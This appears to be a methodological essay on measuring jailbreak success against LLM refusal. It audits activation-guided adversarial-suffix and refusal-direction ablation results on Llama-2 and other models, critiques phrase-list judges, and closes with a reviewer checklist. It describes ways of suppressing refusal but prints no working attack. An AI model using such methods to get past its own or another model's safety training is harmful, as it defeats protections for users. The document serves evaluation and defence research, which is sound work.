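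Researchers disagree about how often such illusions occur in practice. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition is too broad because it also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in real models to the training and evaluation methods used. Both sides were mainly discussing methods that search for a subspace that produces the intended effect when changed. A difference in means is less at risk because it isn't optimised for that effect, but selecting the best of 160 candidates by their effect on refusal brings back some of the risk. A direction found by gradient descent carries the full risk. Even without a search, an illusion can arise from a direction that mixes two features, as in the example. Makelov and colleagues do not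 reject patching along directions, but they ask for additional evidence that the model really uses the direction.

A restored activation may also be one that no prompt would produce, because it combines the refusal component of a clean prompt with everything else from an attacked one. The model's response to such a combination can be arbitrary. The random restoration is meant to detect this, but it is a weak test, because most random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have little effect on the model. A fairer comparison uses directions along which real prompts vary, such as the difference between two random groups of prompts, rescaled to the size of the restoration. Yu and colleagues used such a direction to judge their cosines, and it would have worked just as well for their restoration. The experimenter should use many of these directions, since Kwon's results varied widely.

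When Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) removed refusal directions from several kinds of model in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, they made each random control direction perpendicular to the model's refusal direction, so that the control could not contain any refusal signal by accident. In their work too, amplifying a direction trained to detect harm didn't control refusal. If a restoration along a detector's direction fails, the cause may therefore be the choice of direction rather than an error in the hypothesis about the attack.

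Later layers can undo an intervention. If the experimenter restores the refusal component only at layer 14, the suffix is still in the prompt, and attention heads in layers 15 and above can read from it and lower the component again. The model then answers, which can be mistaken for evidence that the fall didn't matter. Restoring the component at every layer prevents this, but it is a much stronger intervention and more likely to produce unnatural activations. A sensible approach is to run both tests and, after restoring the component at one layer, to record it at all later layers. If it has returned to its attacked value by layer 20, the restoration didn't last, and the single-layer test can't show whether the fall caused the model to answer.

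A transplant at a single layer has the reverse problem, since later layers can rebuild the refusal signal from the harmful request. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a model can route around the removal of a fixed set of directions in later layers, but they offer this as an explanation and did not measure it directly. Kwon found signs of similar redundancy. Switching off any single attention head in Qwen2.5 1.5B left refusal intact, as did switching off all of the attention in a middle layer. Switching off the first layer's attention stopped the refusals, but only because the model began to produce gibberish, which a judge that looks for refusal phrases would have counted as compliance.

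## Auditing a published result: activation-guided suffixes on Llama-2

Cakar and colleagues tested their five activation objectives on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each objective, they kept the optimised suffix with the lowest training loss and appended it to harmful prompts that the search had not used. They scored the answers with a list of refusal phrases, Meta's Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier. For comparison, they tested the standard output objective, the prompts with no attack, and directional ablation without a suffix. The table gives the share of answers that counted as successes under each scoring method.

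| Condition | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Output objective | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Single (one site) | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Negative (one site, pushed below zero) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Token | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All (every site) | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Directional ablation | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

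Cakar and colleagues base their main conclusions on the phrase column. There, every activation objective matches or beats the output objective, and All raises the success rate by 52 points, compared with 59 for ablation. The All suffix therefore has 88% of ablation's effect when measured by phrases, but less than 2% when measured by the HarmBench classifier, which labelled almost no answers as harmful for any suffix.

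### What the phrase list counted

The phrase list counted 39% of the answers to unattacked prompts as successes, but neither classifier labeled any of those answers harmful. That rate is surprisingly high for a model that nearly always opens its answers to harmful requests with a stock refusal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recorded no successes by phrase matching on 50 unattacked requests to Llama-2 7B. Perhaps Cakar and colleagues used a shorter list, or their test prompts include some that the model answers harmlessly. Reading a few dozen of the unattacked answers would probably show which explanation is right.

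It is tempting to correct for this by subtracting the baseline, but that doesn't work. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers, $t$ the share of harmful answers that a judge counts as successes, and $f$ the share of other answers that it also counts. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = t\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

Without an attack $p$ is about zero, so $f$ is 0.39. If $f$ stayed at 0.39 under the All suffix and the list caught every harmful answer, the true rate would be

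$$p = \frac{0.91 - 0.39}{1 - 0.39} \approx 0.85$$

The HarmBench classifier puts it at 0.01. If that is roughly right, $f$ must have risen to about 0.91, which means the suffix changed the judge's error rate as well as the model's answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that scoring every attack with the same judge doesn't make the comparison fair, because the judge may make more errors on some attacks than on others. It suggests that nonsense suffixes in particular may make a model hallucinate, and that some judges would count the hallucinated answers as successes.

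Cakar and colleagues also ran a faster version of the output attack on four Gemma 3 models and scored it by phrases alone. The success rate on the smallest model was 100%, which they marked with an asterisk because the model had become incoherent. They cite the 34% rate on the 4-billion-parameter model as evidence that current safety training can't withstand "representation-level attacks". But *Improving GCG* (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025), the course paper that reported these experiments earlier, describes this attack as minimising an ordinary output loss, so it does not target an internal representation.

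### Judges and empty answers

The problem with counting non-refusals is well known. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that existing automated judges greatly overstated success compared with human judgement, largely because many of them checked only whether the model refused. It also found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so an attack can stop the refusals and still not produce a useful answer. Its own judge rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) an answer is, each from 1 to 5, and sets $r$ to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The score is

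$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

An answer that agrees to help but says nothing specific or convincing therefore scores zero, the same as a refusal.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared phrase matching with a language-model judge that followed these scoring instructions. Attacks that translated the request into a less common language succeeded in 96.0% of cases under phrase matching and 2.7% under the stricter judge. Of the 50 final answers from Vicuna that the researchers read, 31 only translated the request back into English. For suffix search on Llama-2 7B, the success rates were 34% and 18%, respectively. The researchers had not validated their version of the judge, so these figures are not exact either.

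*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges with human labels. StrongREJECT agreed well with people, as did JADES, which breaks each request into smaller criteria and scores them separately. The HarmBench classifier was also competitive.

The HarmBench classifier could still have missed many harmful answers from Cakar and colleagues' suffixes. The best evidence on this comes from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which ran eight judges on the same outputs, including Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to 520 harmful requests with a suffix. One of the researchers labelled these answers by hand and found 22 successes, or 4.2%. The phrase list gave 6.7% and the HarmBench classifier 4.4%. The published totals imply that the classifier missed 5 of the 22 successes and wrongly counted 6 other answers as successes. If it caught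 the same share of harmful answers in Cakar and colleagues' test, a reading of 1% would mean a true rate of slightly over 1%.

This estimate relies on one annotator and a different set of prompts. The classifier did much worse on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where it missed 16 of 26 successes. Of those misses, 14 were answers to misinformation requests, such as requests for fake news, so the classifier would miss more successes on a test set with many such requests. But it counted 62% of the ablated model's answers to Cakar and colleagues' own prompts as harmful, so it can evidently recognise harmful answers to those prompts.

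Wan and colleagues also tested directional ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their phrase list gave an attack success rate of 76.5% and the HarmBench classifier gave 88.7%, whereas Cakar and colleagues got 98% and 62%, respectively, for the same kind of intervention on the same model. Wan and colleagues' phrase list may have given the lower figure partly because its 37 phrases include "never" and "is not", which can easily appear in a harmful answer. A phrase list can therefore overestimate or underestimate the success rate, and a correction worked out for one list may not hold for another.

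### Explanations for the low harmfulness scores

Cakar and colleagues report the model's behavior on held-out prompts, but not its refusal component on those prompts. At least four explanations could account for why the suffixes removed refusal phrases without producing harmful answers. The table gives the measurements that would support each. Its values for the refusal component use the scale of the earlier worked example, in which harmful prompts average 8.0 alone and 7.4 with a random suffix, and harmless prompts average 2.0.

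| Explanation | Refusal component with the attack suffix | What a reader finds in the answers | Harmful answers with suffix and ablation together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The component did not fall on unseen prompts | About 7.4 | Refusals in unlisted words, or the same oddities that random suffixes produce | About 62% |
| It fell too little | Clearly below 7.4 but far above 2.0 | Refusals, hedged replies and an occasional harmful answer | About 62% |
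| It fell, but the suffix spoiled the answer | About 2.0 | Incoherent or off-topic text, on harmless prompts too | Far below 62% |
| The classifiers erred | Any value | Many harmful answers that the classifiers missed | Any value by the classifiers, but high by a human reader |

The last column describes a test that Cakar and colleagues did not report, although they already had the tools for it. The experimenter appends the suffix and ablates the refusal direction in the same run. Ablation alone gives 62% harmful answers. If the combination also gives about 62%, the suffix isn't stopping the model from writing harmful answers, so it must have failed on its own because it left too much of the refusal signal in place. If the combined rate is near zero, the suffix prevents harmful answers even when the refusal direction is ablated, and lowering the refusal component further wouldn't help.

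Classifier error is the least likely of the four explanations, given Wan and colleagues' results and the 62% under ablation. The phrase list certainly produced errors, but they explain only why its scores are high. The other three remain plausible.

The short search is one reason to think that the component did not fall enough. Kehe and colleagues suspected that the search had not converged. The output objective also scored zero by the HarmBench classifier here, whereas Xiao and colleagues' suffixes succeeded on more than half of new requests with the same model and classifier. So Cakar and colleagues were probably comparing weak versions of all these attacks, and their results may be poor evidence of how the objectives would compare after a longer search.

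But if the component hardly moved, something else must have raised the phrase score from 0.39 to 0.91. The suffix may, for example, make the request look garbled, so the model asks what the user means or answers some other question. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to incomplete requests, correspond to distinct directions. A suffix could therefore lower the safety-related component while giving the model another reason not to answer. This would count as a spoiled answer in the table, and a reader would notice it quickly.

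The course paper included one internal measurement, which the published version leaves out. Kehe and colleagues measured the overall distance between activations for prompts with a suffix and activations for the same prompts under ablation. The distance was about 360 without a suffix and between 380 and 430 with one, so every suffix moved the activations further from the ablated ones. They concluded that ablation changes the activations very little and that suffixes change them much more.

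This is a reasonable reading, but the measurement can't show whether the refusal component fell. Like a loss based on the distance to a target activation, it mixes the refusal component with changes in every other direction. Suppose the component at one site is 8 without a suffix, so the distance there is also 8. A suffix that removes the whole component but shifts the activation by 20 in other directions has a distance of 20. Another suffix that leaves the component at 8 and shifts the activation by only 15 in other directions has a distance of $\sqrt{64 + 225} = 17$. By this measure, the suffix that left the component unchanged looks more like ablation than the one that removed it. Kehe and colleagues also reported cosine similarities, several of them slightly above 1. A cosine can't exceed 1, so these are probably rounding errors, and the differences between the methods were about as small.

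### From the best objective to the location of refusal

Cakar and colleagues found that the All objective did better than Single, and inferred that refusal is distributed across the forward pass. An earlier version of the work was presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop as *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*. It reported the opposite, that targeting one site worked better than targeting all of them, and concluded that refusal is "causally localized". The two abstracts differ only in the sentences about this result.

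The course paper's scores have the same ranking as the workshop version:

| Objective | Phrases, course paper | Phrases, published version | HarmBench, course paper | HarmBench, published version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Single | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The ranking by phrases changed because All rose by 16 points, while the other two barely moved. Between the course paper and the published version, the researchers changed the training prompts and replaced the separate refusal direction for each layer with a single direction shared by all layers. Either change could have caused the rise, as could chance variation in the new search. Both versions tested the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the change in ranking can't reflect a change in where the model computes refusal.

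By the HarmBench classifier, Single scored higher than All and every other suffix both times. This is weak evidence that targeting one site produces a few harmful answers that the output objective doesn't. But the numbers are tiny. If there were 100 test prompts, the published 0.04 would be four answers. Even if the output objective failed on all four of those prompts, an exact paired test would give a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$.

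The phrase scores are also imprecise. With 100 prompts, the 7-point gap between All and Single has a standard error of about 4.7 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. This error covers only variation between prompts. The 16-point change in All suggests that another search could also change the scores a lot.

Even a precise, repeatable lead for All would not show where the model represents refusal. All may score higher because it gives the search richer gradients, as Cakar and colleagues acknowledge. To rule this out, they would need to show that each search lowered the refusal component at its own target sites by a similar amount on held-out prompts. Otherwise, Single may have lost because its search failed rather than because it had the wrong target. The results for Layer and Token also don't fit a simple account in which refusal is spread across layers and positions.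 Both cover more sites than Single, so we would expect at least one of them to score higher, but both scored lower.

Interventions on the model are a more direct test of where refusal is located, because they don't depend on how well a search went. *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized* describes an experiment that ablates each layer using that layer's own refusal direction, then repeats this but leaves out the layer that Arditi and colleagues' method would choose. If refusal still disappears, intervening at the chosen layer isn't necessary to remove it. This wouldn't prove that other layers compute refusal independently, because ablation at a later layer also removes whatever the chosen layer wrote into the residual stream.

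### Reversing the sign of the objective

A search guided by an internal measure may succeed for reasons unrelated to that measure. The sign-reversal control tests this by running the same search but favouring prompts with more of the refusal signal instead of less. If the attack works just as well, the direction of the guidance doesn't explain its success.

Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, used this control on an attack that rewords a jailbreak template by substituting synonyms. In place of the usual output loss, they ranked the candidates with a probe trained to predict refusal from intermediate activations. They then reversed the ranking:

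| Model | Template alone | Favouring less predicted refusal | Favouring more predicted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 0.04 | 0.82 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.92 |

The ranges cover different probes and layers. Reversing the goal made almost no difference in either model, so the high success rates are not evidence that lowering the predicted refusal broke them. Judge error can't explain the result, because a human who didn't know the judge's verdicts agreed with 98 of 100. A likely explanation is that, in each round, the attack ran the top candidates through the full model and stopped as soon as one succeeded. Trying enough rewordings may be sufficient, however the search ranks them. Collu and colleagues also favour this explanation for these small models.

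In a third model, which has 27 billion parameters, probes at the first layer gave success rates of about 0.3, while probes at deeper layers gave 0.73 to 0.82. Collu and colleagues take this as a sign that the guidance matters more in larger models. This is plausible, but they did not report a reversed run for that model, which would have tested this more directly.

The control would also suit Cakar and colleagues' attack if the experimenter reversed their Negative objective. That objective uses the signed refusal component, so reversing it forces the search to raise that component. Most of their objectives square the component instead. Reversing the sign of a squared loss rewards any large component, including a large negative one, so the search might push the activation further from refusal.

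If the reversed suffix also scores about 0.8 by refusal phrases, the rise from 0.39 would come from adding optimised text of any kind. If the reversed suffix scores below a random one, and the refusal components on held-out prompts move in opposite directions in the two runs, the objective works at least partly as its designers intended. The experimenter would still need restoration and transplant tests to show that the component itself causes the effect.

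### A checklist for readers and reviewers

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate, but 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only 5 developed their own. Readers will therefore often have to work out for themselves what a success rate means. These questions cover the main points for an attack that claims to change an internal feature:

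1. Did the researchers check the direction on the model under attack, using unseen prompts and including a removal test?
2. Do they report the feature itself on held-out prompts, or only the training loss and the model's behaviour?
3. Are there results for no attack and for random suffixes of equal length, with the same number of attempts per prompt? In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, changing how many attempts two attacks could make, and how one of them searched, turned a 32-point lead for one into a 50-point lead for the other.
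4. Does success mean that the model didn't refuse, that it did what the request asked, or that its answer could cause harm?
5. Which judge did they use, with what version, prompt and cutoff? Wan and colleagues took one set of scores from 1 to 5 and got a success rate of 4.6% when counting scores of 3 and above, but 1.3% when counting only the maximum.
6. Did a person read a sample of the answers, including some from unattacked prompts, and does the conclusion hold under a second judge?
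7. How many suffixes from separate searches does each result cover?
8. What happens when the search runs with the objective's sign reversed?
9. If the paper claims that the feature caused the behaviour, did the researchers restore the feature under attack and transplant its change into clean runs?
10. If it claims to show where the feature is located, did they intervene at those sites, or only compare how well different objectives worked?
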